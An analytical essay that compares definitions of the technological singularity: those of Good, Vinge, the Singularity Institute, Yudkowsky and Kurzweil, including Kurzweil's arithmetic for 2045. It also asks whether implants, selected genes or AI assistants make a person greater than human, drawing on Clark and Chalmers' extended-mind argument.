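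The drawback of copies is that they tend to think alike. If three quarters of the variance in Miles's model were common to all the agents, the best of a thousand suggestions would average about 132 instead of 165. A thousand copies of an agent that played chess at an average level would still lose to a grandmaster, so forming a company would not make them superhuman at the game. They might also do worse than a human company that could hire a grandmaster. If one of the agents were a chess program that could beat every human, the company would win, but the program would already be superhuman at chess on its own.

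The largest difference is that a company that developed AI and consisted mainly of AI agents could change the programs its members run on, whereas a human company can retrain or replace its staff but can't rewrite their brains. This would also close a gap in Good's argument, which is that a machine could outdo each of its designers without outdoing the whole team. Here the team is itself the candidate, so if it can build a better team, it no longer matters how it compares with individuals.

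## The Singularity Institute's definition: smarter minds by any technology

An influential definition of the singularity, "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", came from the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under this definition, a person with an implant or altered genes could bring about the singularity just as a machine could. The institute's list of routes did not include people with better computers on their desks or companies, which can retrain their staff but can't rebuild their brains. The list implies that neither counts, but the institute never addresses them directly in its introductory pages.

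### How the wording developed

Yudkowsky took the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, he recalled reading a passage in Vinge's *True Names* about a point where extrapolation breaks down. He immediately thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring Into The Singularity". He announced the essay in a mailing-list message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), along with a practical guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the time, so enhanced people were part of his thinking from the start.

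During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was a real event that happens to a civilisation, and that Vinge had noticed it rather than invented it. Yudkowsky described it as coming through a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself. But in his reply to Hanson he treated enhancement as another route to the same event, and granted that if it came through "neurological enhancement", his description of a seed AI would be irrelevant.

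*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999, revised until 2001), which proposed founding the institute, contains almost all of the institute's formula in the phrase "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". It also calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the "old definition". For those who wanted to bring the singularity about, it adds the more demanding goal of having at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. A woman whose implant made her smarter than anyone else, but who had no influence over events, would satisfy the old definition without achieving that goal.

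The institute kept the old definition. *The Singularity Institute*, a blog post from April 2004, quotes its website as naming three possible routes: enhancing the human brain, linking it directly to computers, and AI. A longer text, *What is the Singularity?* (2010), survives in a blogger's copy and appears to be the institute's own introduction, since it refers to one of Yudkowsky's papers as "our" work. It names five technologies:

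- artificial intelligence;
- direct brain–computer interfaces;
- biological augmentation of the brain;
- genetic engineering;
- detailed scans of a brain, followed by computer emulation.

Vinge's 1993 list included a large network that wakes up, possibly together with its users. The institute's list leaves this out, and every item on it produces either a new mind or a changed brain. This omission does more to exclude companies than anything in the definition itself.

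### Equal in the definition, unequal in the plans

According to *What is the Singularity?*, any of the five technologies would be enough if it became sophisticated enough to create a smarter-than-human mind. That mind would not have to improve itself or think unusually fast. One mind "significantly beyond the humanly possible level" would represent a singularity, although the paper predicts that others would follow.

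"Humanly possible" is a higher bar than the smartest person alive, though the text doesn't discuss the difference. If doctors assembled the best combination of genes already found in the population, and the resulting child became the smartest person in history, she would arguably still be within the humanly possible, because ordinary reproduction could in principle have produced her. Genetic engineering would clearly meet this standard only if it went beyond natural variation.

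The text notes that signals travel along the fastest neurons at about 150 metres per second, two million times slower than light, so minds much faster than ours seem physically possible. But it treats speed as comparatively unimportant and, like Chalmers, doesn't count a faster mind as a smarter one. An emulation of an average person would therefore not qualify merely by running fast. It would need some further improvement, such as more processing power for the mental processes that make people intelligent.

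The text compares humans with chimpanzees to argue that such improvements could be small. Human brains are about three times as large, and the two species' DNA is 98.4% similar. The remaining 1.6% of three billion base pairs is 48 million pairs, or 12 million bytes at two bits per pair. That is a small amount of information, but the right 12 million bytes could still be hard to find, just as a short password can be very hard to guess.

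Yudkowsky never thought the routes were equally promising. In *The Plan to Singularity* he called AI the best candidate and said it would be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. The plan included "emergency neurotranscendence", attaching tiny devices to neurons to increase the brain's power, as a fallback in case nanotechnology arrived first. Although the enhanced person would be greater than human under the definition, her main role in the plan was to write a seed AI, or at least save humanity from the consequences of nanotechnology.

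His rough dates for the technologies are surprising in this light. He guessed 2015 for the first adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality, 2020 for AI and for headbands that linked minds to computers, and 2040 for uploading. Each date assumed that none of the other technologies had yet had any effect. The re-engineered adults came first, but greater rationality might not have made them smarter than everyone else.

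### The requirement of better hardware

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that any intelligence beyond the human "has to involve a hardware improvement", and that a new personal philosophy would not be enough. The manifesto is dated 1 January 2000, but he revised it in April 2001, so the quoted words could come from either date.

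He was trying to keep religious prophecy and mysticism out of the concept. He explained that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. A brilliant idea would not count as technology by this test, because it doesn't involve pressing a button. His examples of technologies that would count were AI, "neurohacking" and interfaces between neurons and computers.

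This rules out the person with a new philosophy, but it doesn't mention tools or companies. The button test would even include tools, because people operate spreadsheets by pressing buttons, and a new desktop computer is a hardware improvement. The requirement, read literally, would also exclude a seed AI that became smarter by rewriting its software on the same computer, which was the route Yudkowsky favoured. He must have meant more broadly that technology has to change or create the system that does the thinking. On that reading, an implant counts and a desktop computer does not, but this is an inference from his examples and the institute's list.

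Yudkowsky came closer to discussing companies elsewhere in the manifesto, where he wrote that a thousand-person organisation exists only as "a common delusion" in the heads of its members. He was arguing that organisations have no moral authority over their members, not that they lack intelligence. But anyone who took the remark literally could hardly regard a company as a mind greater than those of its employees.

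In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) illustrated why an implant might differ from a tool by imagining Kasparov combined with the chess computer Deep Blue. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and "blink out for a fraction of a second" while the machine examined a million moves. If the two were more closely integrated, every position he consciously considered would already include the results of the machine's search through a million possibilities, whereas with a laptop he would only read the results on a screen.

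Training makes the hardware requirement harder to defend. *The Plan to Singularity* suggests that people might learn to think more rationally by watching their own thoughts and emotions on a brain scanner. Yudkowsky calls this intelligence enhancement, and says that his own "effective intelligence" took a big jump when he learned to notice the feeling of rationalising, though no technology had altered his brain. He presumably thought that such training could make someone cleverer but couldn't take them beyond the human range. The manifesto supports this reading, since it allows that a philosophy imported from the superhuman region of Vinge's novel might quadruple people's IQs, "but not here".

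If so, the requirement rests partly on a prediction that no idea or method of training will ever be powerful enough to produce greater-than-human intelligence. If a course of mental exercises did produce people smarter than anyone in history, the definition would have to either include them or exclude a greater-than-human intelligence because of how it came about. The word "technological" permits the exclusion, but then the definition would no longer be about intelligence alone.

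### The argument from unchanged brains

*What is the Singularity?* gives the best reason for treating better brains separately from better tools. People in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, although human brains were the same in both. The text dates the last improvement in intelligence itself to about a hundred thousand years ago and credits it with all the progress since, including everything between the fifteenth century and the twentieth. A new improvement should therefore open a much larger gap than five centuries of better tools did. The institute's 2004 website described this as technology passing an "upper limit on intelligence" that had held since the rise of the human species.

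The argument gives the brain too much credit for the visible break in history, which came from what people learned and passed on. If people have had their present brains for a hundred thousand years and started farming about 12,000 years ago, they spent 88% of that time without farms, cities or writing. GOOD's *Why the Fuss About Intelligence*, a magazine article that makes much the same case, dates the last new level of intelligence to "the rapid rise of humans 12,000 years ago", which is roughly when farming began, not when the brain changed.

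A defender can reply that chimpanzees had the same hundred thousand years and never built a city, and that culture accumulated only in the species with the right brain. This is good reason to think the brain was necessary, but culture was necessary too, and a cleverer species might also need a long time to achieve much. A single greater mind would be enough to meet the definition on the day it appeared, but it might not change history much until it had time, resources and perhaps others like it.

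The argument also requires that technology can lift the limit. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate, doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to drastically superior minds. In response, Yudkowsky admitted that all humans have much the same level of intelligence, which might mark a bottleneck that stops every kind of mind. But he answered that human brains are wired by genes and don't design themselves. The human level therefore shows at most where that process stalls, and a mind that understood its own design might not stall there.

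Yudkowsky thought that giving more neurons to a mental ability would make it faster and better, and that evolution had stopped adding them because they used too much energy. He estimated that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. This fits what he called Algernon's Law, that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If the only disadvantage were the need for more food, a modern person could easily eat more. But a larger brain might have other disadvantages, such as a more dangerous birth. Yudkowsky offered little evidence that extra neurons would help, and said his confidence rested on something he had witnessed and would find hard to prove.

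### Writing, schooling and rising IQ scores

Writing is the most obvious counterexample to an unchanging limit on intelligence. Almost nobody can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their head, but a patient child can do it on paper. If intelligence is what a person can do with the tools available, writing raised the limit thousands of years ago, and printing and computers have raised it since. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* defines intelligence in roughly this way, as skill at turning sensory input into action that achieves goals with limited resources, and concludes that the explosion has already begun. The institute's claim of an unchanging limit holds only if intelligence means an ability the person would still have without such tools.

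Schooling is a harder case, because nobody can take it away. Learning to read physically changes the connections in a child's brain, so it isn't quite true that nothing in the human brain has changed since the fifteenth century. But the brain that children are born with hasn't noticeably changed. A baby from 1450, brought up today, would presumably do as well at school as anyone else. A child whose genes made her smarter than any human would have that advantage in either century, though she might do much less with it without books.

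IQ scores pose a different problem, because they may rise without an equal rise in intelligence. In many industrial countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Over a hundred years that would be 30 points, or two standard deviations. If the rise reflected intelligence across the whole range, one person in 44 at the end would reach a level that one in about 32,000 reached at the start. There would be some 700 times as many people of that ability, and it is hard to believe that no one would have noticed them. James Flynn, the political scientist the effect is named after, made a similar argument that the tests could not be measuring intelligence alone.

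Some of the rise may still be real, and some of that may come from better brains. A lack of iodine in pregnancy can harm a child's brain, so iodised salt is a technology that makes some people smarter by a physical change. It meets the hardware requirement but fails the smartest-human test, because it helps people reach the normal range and doesn't take anyone past the top of it.

The best reply to all these cases therefore uses two conditions. The candidate must exceed what the best people can do, and the improvement must be in the system that does the thinking. Writing fails the second condition because the improvement is on the paper, and iodised salt fails the first because it improves brains without making any of them better than the best human minds. An implant that made someone cleverer than anyone before her would satisfy both. Schooling is harder to exclude, because it changes the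 brain and has probably produced thinkers who could do things that no unschooled person could. To exclude it, the institute would have to distinguish a brain that has learned from a brain with a greater capacity to learn. Some philosophers would also object that a notebook can be part of the mind of the person who relies on it.

Another reason to treat tools differently is their effects. *What is the Singularity?* describes technology as a product of intelligence that might "turn around and enhance intelligence", so that smarter minds build still smarter ones. Sullivan's chip engineers already seemed to be in such a loop. Yudkowsky answered a similar point in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He expected that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers would reduce the doubling time of chip performance from 18 months to perhaps 17, because computing was not what limited their research.

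The figures follow if the engineers' thinking takes 17 of the 18 months and their computers take the remaining one. Infinitely fast computers would then save one month, while engineers who thought twice as fast would save eight and a half. On these assumptions, better brains matter far more than better tools. But the assumptions only fit tools that do little of the engineers' thinking. If software took over most of that thinking, improving the software would have the larger effect, although by then it might itself be a candidate for a smarter mind.

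*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of exchanges between Hanson and Yudkowsky, also considers Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart's team built tools to help people think and used them to build better tools, but never got far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky gave his explanation in the title of a post, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The case supports his view of tools, at least those of the 1960s, but it can't show that better brains would have succeeded where the tools failed.

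### Three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky thought people were conflating several ideas. His essay on three schools of thought, which MIRI (2007) published on its blog, gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
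| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than the smartest existing humans will create smarter minds still | The process runs away and quickly reaches superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making such predictions contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, under which a person would have to be as smart as the new minds to know what they would do. Extending Moore's law also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress would speed up once it no longer depended on the speed of human neurons.

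He compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 others, one improvement would lead to an average total of ten, counting itself, before the process stopped, whereas with an average of 1.1 the expected total has no limit.

Yudkowsky's three schools resemble the three claims that Bostrom separated in 1998. The main difference is that Yudkowsky's third school explains how minds far beyond human ones would come about, while Bostrom's third claim was only that they would exist. Yudkowsky complained that many definitions did not separate premises from conclusions. An old Extropian definition, for example, placed the singularity at the moment of fastest technological progress without explaining why that moment should matter.

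The institute's definition would also fail this standard if it stood alone. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools share its premise, "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence," but draw different conclusions from it. That is arguably an advantage, since people can agree that the event has happened while they argue about its consequences. Enhanced people fit both schools, while the accelerating-change school doesn't require smarter-than-human minds. Brain–computer interfaces are one of Yudkowsky's examples of technology that improves on human intelligence, and he thought their users would probably design the next generation of interfaces.

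### Why Yudkowsky gave up the word

Yudkowsky had worried about the word since the manifesto, in which he warned that people easily distort or hijack such a powerful concept. He was still fairly tolerant then, and counted people as fellow supporters even if they used "singularity" to mean a drastic change caused by accelerating technology. In 2007 it annoyed him when people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism: the vague impression that a group of nerds expected something enormous and unspecified to happen.

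The confusion also affected how people understood Yudkowsky. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil.

Yudkowsky eventually told readers to forget the word "singularity", saying that it had meant something much narrower when the institute was founded and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". The singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. He described the issue as the prospect that technology, possibly AI, would break the upper bound on intelligence. This is the institute's old definition, and it could still include enhanced humans.

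"Intelligence explosion", the usual replacement for "singularity", has a different meaning. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and treats "singularity" as just a name that later authors gave to Good's idea. But under the institute's earlier account, one smarter-than-human mind was enough for a singularity, even if it never improved itself. A woman with an enhanced brain and no interest in technology could have been a singularity by herself, but not an intelligence explosion.

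Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* leaves out enhanced humans and considers only explosions driven by AI. It distinguishes these by whether AI improves software alone, software and chip technology, or chip production as well.

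## Kurzweil's merger: all human intelligence as the measure

The Singularity Institute required only one mind beyond the human range. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky placed in the accelerating-change school, sets a far higher threshold. Good compared his machine with any single person, however clever, while Kurzweil compares machine intelligence with that of all humans combined. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and dates it to 2045, because he expected the machine intelligence produced that year to be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005.

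Kurzweil also changed what must exceed human intelligence, from a mind to a whole civilisation in which people have merged with their machines. Enhancement is therefore part of the event, whereas for Vinge and the institute it was one way to get a greater-than-human mind, and a machine would do just as well. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the brain to extend human thinking, and the nonbiological part of that thinking to outgrow the biological part in the 2030s.

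The book's jacket summary calls this merging "the essence of the Singularity". But in *A singularity q + a*, a set of answers to questions about the book, Kurzweil (2005) calls the merger "just the precursor". In that account, machines then redesign themselves faster and faster, and the singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. Kurzweil therefore gives more than one sign of the singularity, and these signs need not appear in the same year.

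### Human-level machines in 2029, the singularity in 2045

Kurzweil expects machines to reach the human level by 2029, 16 years before the singularity. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' reconstruction of the book's argument, reports that he bet a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The book's idea of the human level also includes artistic ability, moving through the physical world and responding well to emotions.

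In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his talks, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that the 2029 machine would match or beat any human at anything that person can do. This is close to the harder version of the smartest-human test, which uses the best person in each field. However, PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him as saying that for a few years AI might not surpass "the top humans in a few key skills", such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. His machines would still pass Vinge's test and the institute's, and perhaps Good's, in the early 2030s. Most of the people in the earlier sections would then say that the singularity had happened.

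Diamandis asked why the singularity should take until 2045. Kurzweil replied that human-level machines would be like having more humans, which "amplifies us" but isn't the same thing. His answer makes sense because he measures the singularity against all human intelligence. If one machine equals one brain, a million machines add only 0.01% to a population of ten billion.

Kurzweil makes the same distinction in the book with larger numbers. He expected that by the early 2030s, each year's new computers would have about as much capacity as all living human brains. He wrote that this "will not represent the Singularity" because it would not yet be a profound expansion of our intelligence.

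### How he gets to 2045

The calculation uses calculations per second (cps) as its unit.

1. A computer needs about 10^16 cps to do what a brain does. Ten billion people therefore have about 10^26 cps between them.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 cps, and the world spends $10^12 a year on computation. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year adds 10^26 cps, as much as all the brains.
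3. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps. With the same spending, each year adds 10^35 cps, a billion times as much as all the brains.

On this scale, one enhanced person would barely bring Kurzweil's singularity closer. An implant that gave a woman a million times the capacity of an ordinary brain might let her outthink anyone who ever lived, but she would have only 10^22 cps, one ten-thousandth of the human total.

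The date depends heavily on the price of computation. Between the second step and the third, the amount of computation that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold. If the early 2030s means 2032, that requires 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every 5.2 months. Yet in his answers to questions, Kurzweil says that the power of information technology doubles about every year, which gives a billionfold increase in thirty years. He also expects the rate to rise, and without that the date would be 2062.

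Growth since 2005 has been slower still. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the first book appeared, after adjusting for inflation. Over roughly 18 years, that is one doubling every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 262,000.

The table starts from his figure for 2032 and changes one other assumption at a time.

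| Assumption changed | Doubling every 5.2 months | Every year | Every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2045 | 2062 | 2072 |
| A brain needs 10^19 cps | 2049 | 2072 | 2085 |
| Spending is ten times higher | 2044 | 2059 | 2067 |
| A millionfold lead is enough | 2041 | 2052 | 2059 |
| Equality is enough | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |

The figure of 10^19 is Kurzweil's own estimate for a simulation that reproduces the fine detail inside every neuron. Assuming eight billion people instead of ten billion moves the date by less than half a year.

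The required lead is a much more important assumption, and the least supported. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive, and suggests that a billionfold lead makes more sense as an upper bound. Kurzweil's own remarks strengthen the objection. He argues that machines with the same capacity as our brains would be more powerful than we are, because they can share skills and always run at full capacity, while people use their brains poorly. On that view, machines overtake humanity in the early 2030s, but he says little about why the transformation needs a factor of a billion rather than a thousand.

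AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with the total capacity of all brains. This is a small problem. If production doubles every year and machines last five years, the total in use is just under twice the latest year's output, so correcting the comparison makes the date about a year earlier.

More importantly, the calculation leaves out the merger. It includes no figure for how many people have connected their brains to machines, or how closely, so it would still give 2045 if everyone refused to connect.

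### What he kept and changed after 2024

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps the date of 2045 but defines the singularity as the merger itself, which Kurzweil had called a precursor in 2005. He writes that layers of virtual neurons in the cloud will extend people's brains and give them "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us".

The change is also smaller. If people shared the 10^35 cps of the original calculation equally, each would have a billion times the capacity of a brain, which is a thousand times more than a millionfold gain. At his original rate of growth, the lower figure should have brought the date forward by about four years. At the rate he reports since 2005, it offsets some of the delay, but the event would still fall in 2059.

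He has not moved the date since. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, also described in *Ray Kurzweil*, he again predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a millionfold expansion by 2045, and called the second date "a conservative estimate". In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that human-level AI would certainly come by 2029, according to Cha's article in the Korean newspaper *Kukmin Ilbo*, *Kurzweil: "Deaths from ageing will disappear after 2032"*.

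His other statements from 2026 concern the merger. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that hopes to connect brains to computers with inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery. International Business Times Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* quotes him as saying at the company's event that "we want to merge the smartphone with the brain". The headset on display there was a non-working mock-up.

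In the Barcelona talk, Kurzweil says a connection inside the head will differ from a phone because people won't know whether an answer came from their own neurons or from the AI. Vinge's superhuman with extraordinary intuition wouldn't know either.

### Whether more computing power means more intelligence

One of Kurzweil's examples shows why a count of calculations can't measure intelligence. He estimates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state often enough to represent about 10^42 calculations per second, which is 10^16 times his figure for all humanity, yet the rock does no useful computation. Kurzweil therefore counts only useful computation, and if a simpler method would give the same result, he counts only what the simpler method needs. But the calculation for 2045 makes no such deduction for machines and includes the full capacity of every computer people buy, whatever they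 use it for.

Kurzweil accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. Scanners and databases of brain scans were improving exponentially, and he thought the brain's basic design must be fairly compact because the human genome, after compression, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information. The genome describes the wiring of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, only once, and the growing brain repeats the pattern billions of times.

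Researchers at the University of Texas had already simulated a small piece of cerebellum, with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. They trained the simulation with a tone and a simulated puff of air to the eyelid. Once tuned, it learned to respond to the tone alone, much as people and animals do. When they removed parts of the network, the results resembled those from rabbits with damage to the same region.

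This is evidence that scientists can turn data about the brain into working models. But the cerebellum is unusually uniform, and Kurzweil says the cortex, which does most of what we call thinking, is the part scientists understand least. AI Impacts adds that he never translates progress in understanding the brain into a timeline, so he hasn't shown that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

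AI has not taken the route he described. In 2024 he attributed its recent successes to new algorithms and large amounts of data, and language models such as GPT-4 did not come from brain scans. This helps his forecast for 2029, because it no longer depends on progress in neuroscience, but it also makes his original argument for the software mostly irrelevant.

He gave a better reply in Barcelona, where he said that gains in software multiply gains in hardware. If programs became twice as efficient every year and the price of hardware halved every 16 months, effective computing power would double about every seven months, and the billionfold lead would arrive in 2049.

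This answers the complaint about slow hardware, but not the doubt about what the extra computation would achieve. If Vinge's half-joking law about software holds, even a billionfold gain in hardware might achieve little.

Adding up brains has a similar weakness. Every brain counts as 10^16 cps, so von Neumann's counts for no more than anyone else's, and the smartest person alive contributes one ten-billionth of the total. A vast number of badly programmed computers could exceed that total without outdoing a single competent person at anything, while a machine that surpassed everyone at everything might use only a tiny fraction of that computing power. A machine can therefore pass Kurzweil's test and fail the smartest-human test, or the reverse.

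### Whether anyone is surpassed

Suppose a woman receives an implant with the same capacity as her brain, and the implant's capacity doubles every year. It supplies half of her total capacity at first, two thirds after one year and 99.9% after ten. She becomes far more capable, but nothing overtakes her, because the growing intelligence is her own. If everyone has such an implant, the whole civilisation changes in the same way, without humans ever being surpassed.

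Kurzweil agrees that the change will be gradual. When asked about public opposition, he wrote that we will reach the singularity through "a great many small steps". He also told Diamandis that he expects exponential growth, not a sudden takeoff. In the 2024 book, he explains that "singularity" is a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a large change with our present intelligence, and that people will enhance their minds fast enough to adapt as it happens. This is very close to Lorrey's view that the singularity is a horizon that people approach but never reach.

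Kurzweil's best answer to the problem is the comparison with people who don't merge. If the singularity comes when *unenhanced* people can't follow technical progress, the baseline stays fixed even as others enhance themselves. But nobody can follow all technical progress now, so the criterion would have to specify how much of it unenhanced people must fail to follow, and whether the smartest of them count.

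The merger also raises the question of whose intelligence would be greater. Kurzweil insists that the civilisation of the 2040s will still be human, because he defines humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says of expanding how we think, "That's the definition of humans." By that definition, nothing that people turn themselves into could be greater than human.

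The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted by Fortune on the same question, warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their lives. If she is right, Kurzweil's merger would replace people one at a time with something more intelligent, closer to what Good had in mind than to an enhanced person. The calculation for 2045 would be the same either way, because it measures the amount of intelligence regardless of whose it is.

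## Implants, selected genes and AI assistants: when is a person enhanced?

Kurzweil expects nearly everyone to merge with machines, but it is unclear what counts as enhancement even in a single person. Suppose Ana has a brain implant that calculates and searches for her, Ben grew from an embryo that doctors chose for its genes, and Carla has an ordinary brain and a strong AI assistant on her phone. All three can solve problems that no one without such help has managed to solve.

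The Singularity Institute would have counted Ana and Ben, because technology changed or created the system that does their thinking, but not Carla. Vinge would have counted Carla only if her link to the assistant was intimate enough. Ben is the easiest to classify because all his ability is in his own brain. Ana and Carla are harder. The same program might give both of them the same answers, so anyone who counts only Ana has to explain why the implant matters.

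### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it also counts when it happens outside. They describe three ways to judge whether a shape on a screen will fit a socket. A person can rotate the shape in her imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in the future, use a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. The implant does the same computation as the computer, so if using the implant is thinking, they see no good reason to deny that pressing the button is thinking too.

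The computer game Tetris has a button that rotates shapes. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally by 90 degrees, but only about 300 to select the button and have the computer do it. Players used the button both to find out whether a shape would fit and to put it in place.

Clark and Chalmers then turn to belief. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features of his case: he rarely acts without consulting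 the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it earlier. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary for belief.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the argument into two parts, one about processing and one about particular beliefs. Carla's case depends mostly on processing. Otto's notebook contains only what he once knew, so it can make up for a bad memory but can't work anything out. An assistant is more like the rotating shape, because it can produce a proof Carla has never thought of.

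Even so, Otto's habit of accepting what he reads creates a problem for Carla. If she checks every answer, she is treating the assistant as an adviser, which counts against its being part of her mind. If she accepts every answer, her case is closer to Otto's, but she contributes little more than a clerk who copies out a machine's results. So the assistant becomes more fully part of her mind as she does less of the work herself. Ana has the same problem if her implant's answers appear in her head as convictions.

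### Replies to the argument

The best-known critics, the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, accept that a notebook affects Otto's thinking but deny that it is part of his thinking. They also argue that marks on paper mean something only because people interpret them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. This is a serious objection to Otto's notebook, but it doesn't separate implants from tools. The symbols in Ana's implant may also mean something only because engineers designed them that way, so the objection could exclude her implant as well as Carla's phone.

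Another reply is that a person's real abilities are the ones she can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this, but they answer that reliable access is what matters. They imagine people who plug modules into their brains for extra memory or geometric reasoning, and they say that while a module is plugged in, its processing is as much a part of thought as if it had always been there.

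The most extreme reply is that a person's mind contains only what she is thinking at this moment. Clark and Chalmers grant that this may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has his belief, but it also implies that Inga lacks most of hers. It would be a poor basis for judging intelligence, because much of an expert's skill never becomes conscious.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right and Carla's assistant is part of her mind, she isn't necessarily a greater-than-human intelligence. By the same reasoning, Newton's notebooks were part of his mind, so she would have to outdo Newton working with his notebooks.

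### Where a line could go

There are at least four ways to separate a changed person from a person with a tool. They sort Ana, Ben and Carla differently.

| Possible line | Ana's implant | Ben's genes | Carla's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the skull | Yes, if the computing happens there | Yes | No |
| High bandwidth | Not with the implants of 2026 | Yes | No |
| Constantly available | Almost | Yes | Almost |
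| Ability remains without the device | No | Yes, as there is no device | No |

The skull is the only clear dividing line between Ana and Carla, but Clark and Chalmers object that using it assumes what it is supposed to prove. It also gives strange results. If a surgeon put Carla's phone under her scalp and she kept talking to it as before, she would be no cleverer. Kurzweil's virtual neurons in the cloud would be excluded, although he regards them as central to the merger.

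Constant availability is too easy a test of enhancement. Most people have their phones with them all day, so a definition that relied on availability would count anyone who always carried a good AI assistant as enhanced. Implants can also run out of power, and Clark and Chalmers point out that even biological brains are sometimes unavailable, as in sleep or drunkenness.

Removing the device seems a fairer test because it shows what the person can do alone, but a drop in performance shows only that the device mattered. Ana and Carla would both return to ordinary ability, and a person who lost part of her brain would also do worse. It would be more informative if Ana could no longer think even as well as other people. If she had the implant from infancy, her brain might have grown to depend on it, and removing it would be more like an injury than like losing a phone. That is a good reason to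 treat some implants as part of a person, though it depends on her history and not on where the device is.

### How much an implant carries

Bandwidth can be measured in bits per second. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options conveys 10 bits, so a person who makes one such choice every second communicates at 10 bits per second. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, Stanford researchers reported rates of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second in 2017 for three people with earlier implants. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, later predicted that his devices would beat the record by orders of magnitude.

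Brain implants have not yet raised people above ordinary human ability. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's own figures from January 2026, when 21 people were using its implants. One of them, Nick, controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second within his first week. People without paralysis typically manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move his hands, but it brings him level with an ordinary computer user.

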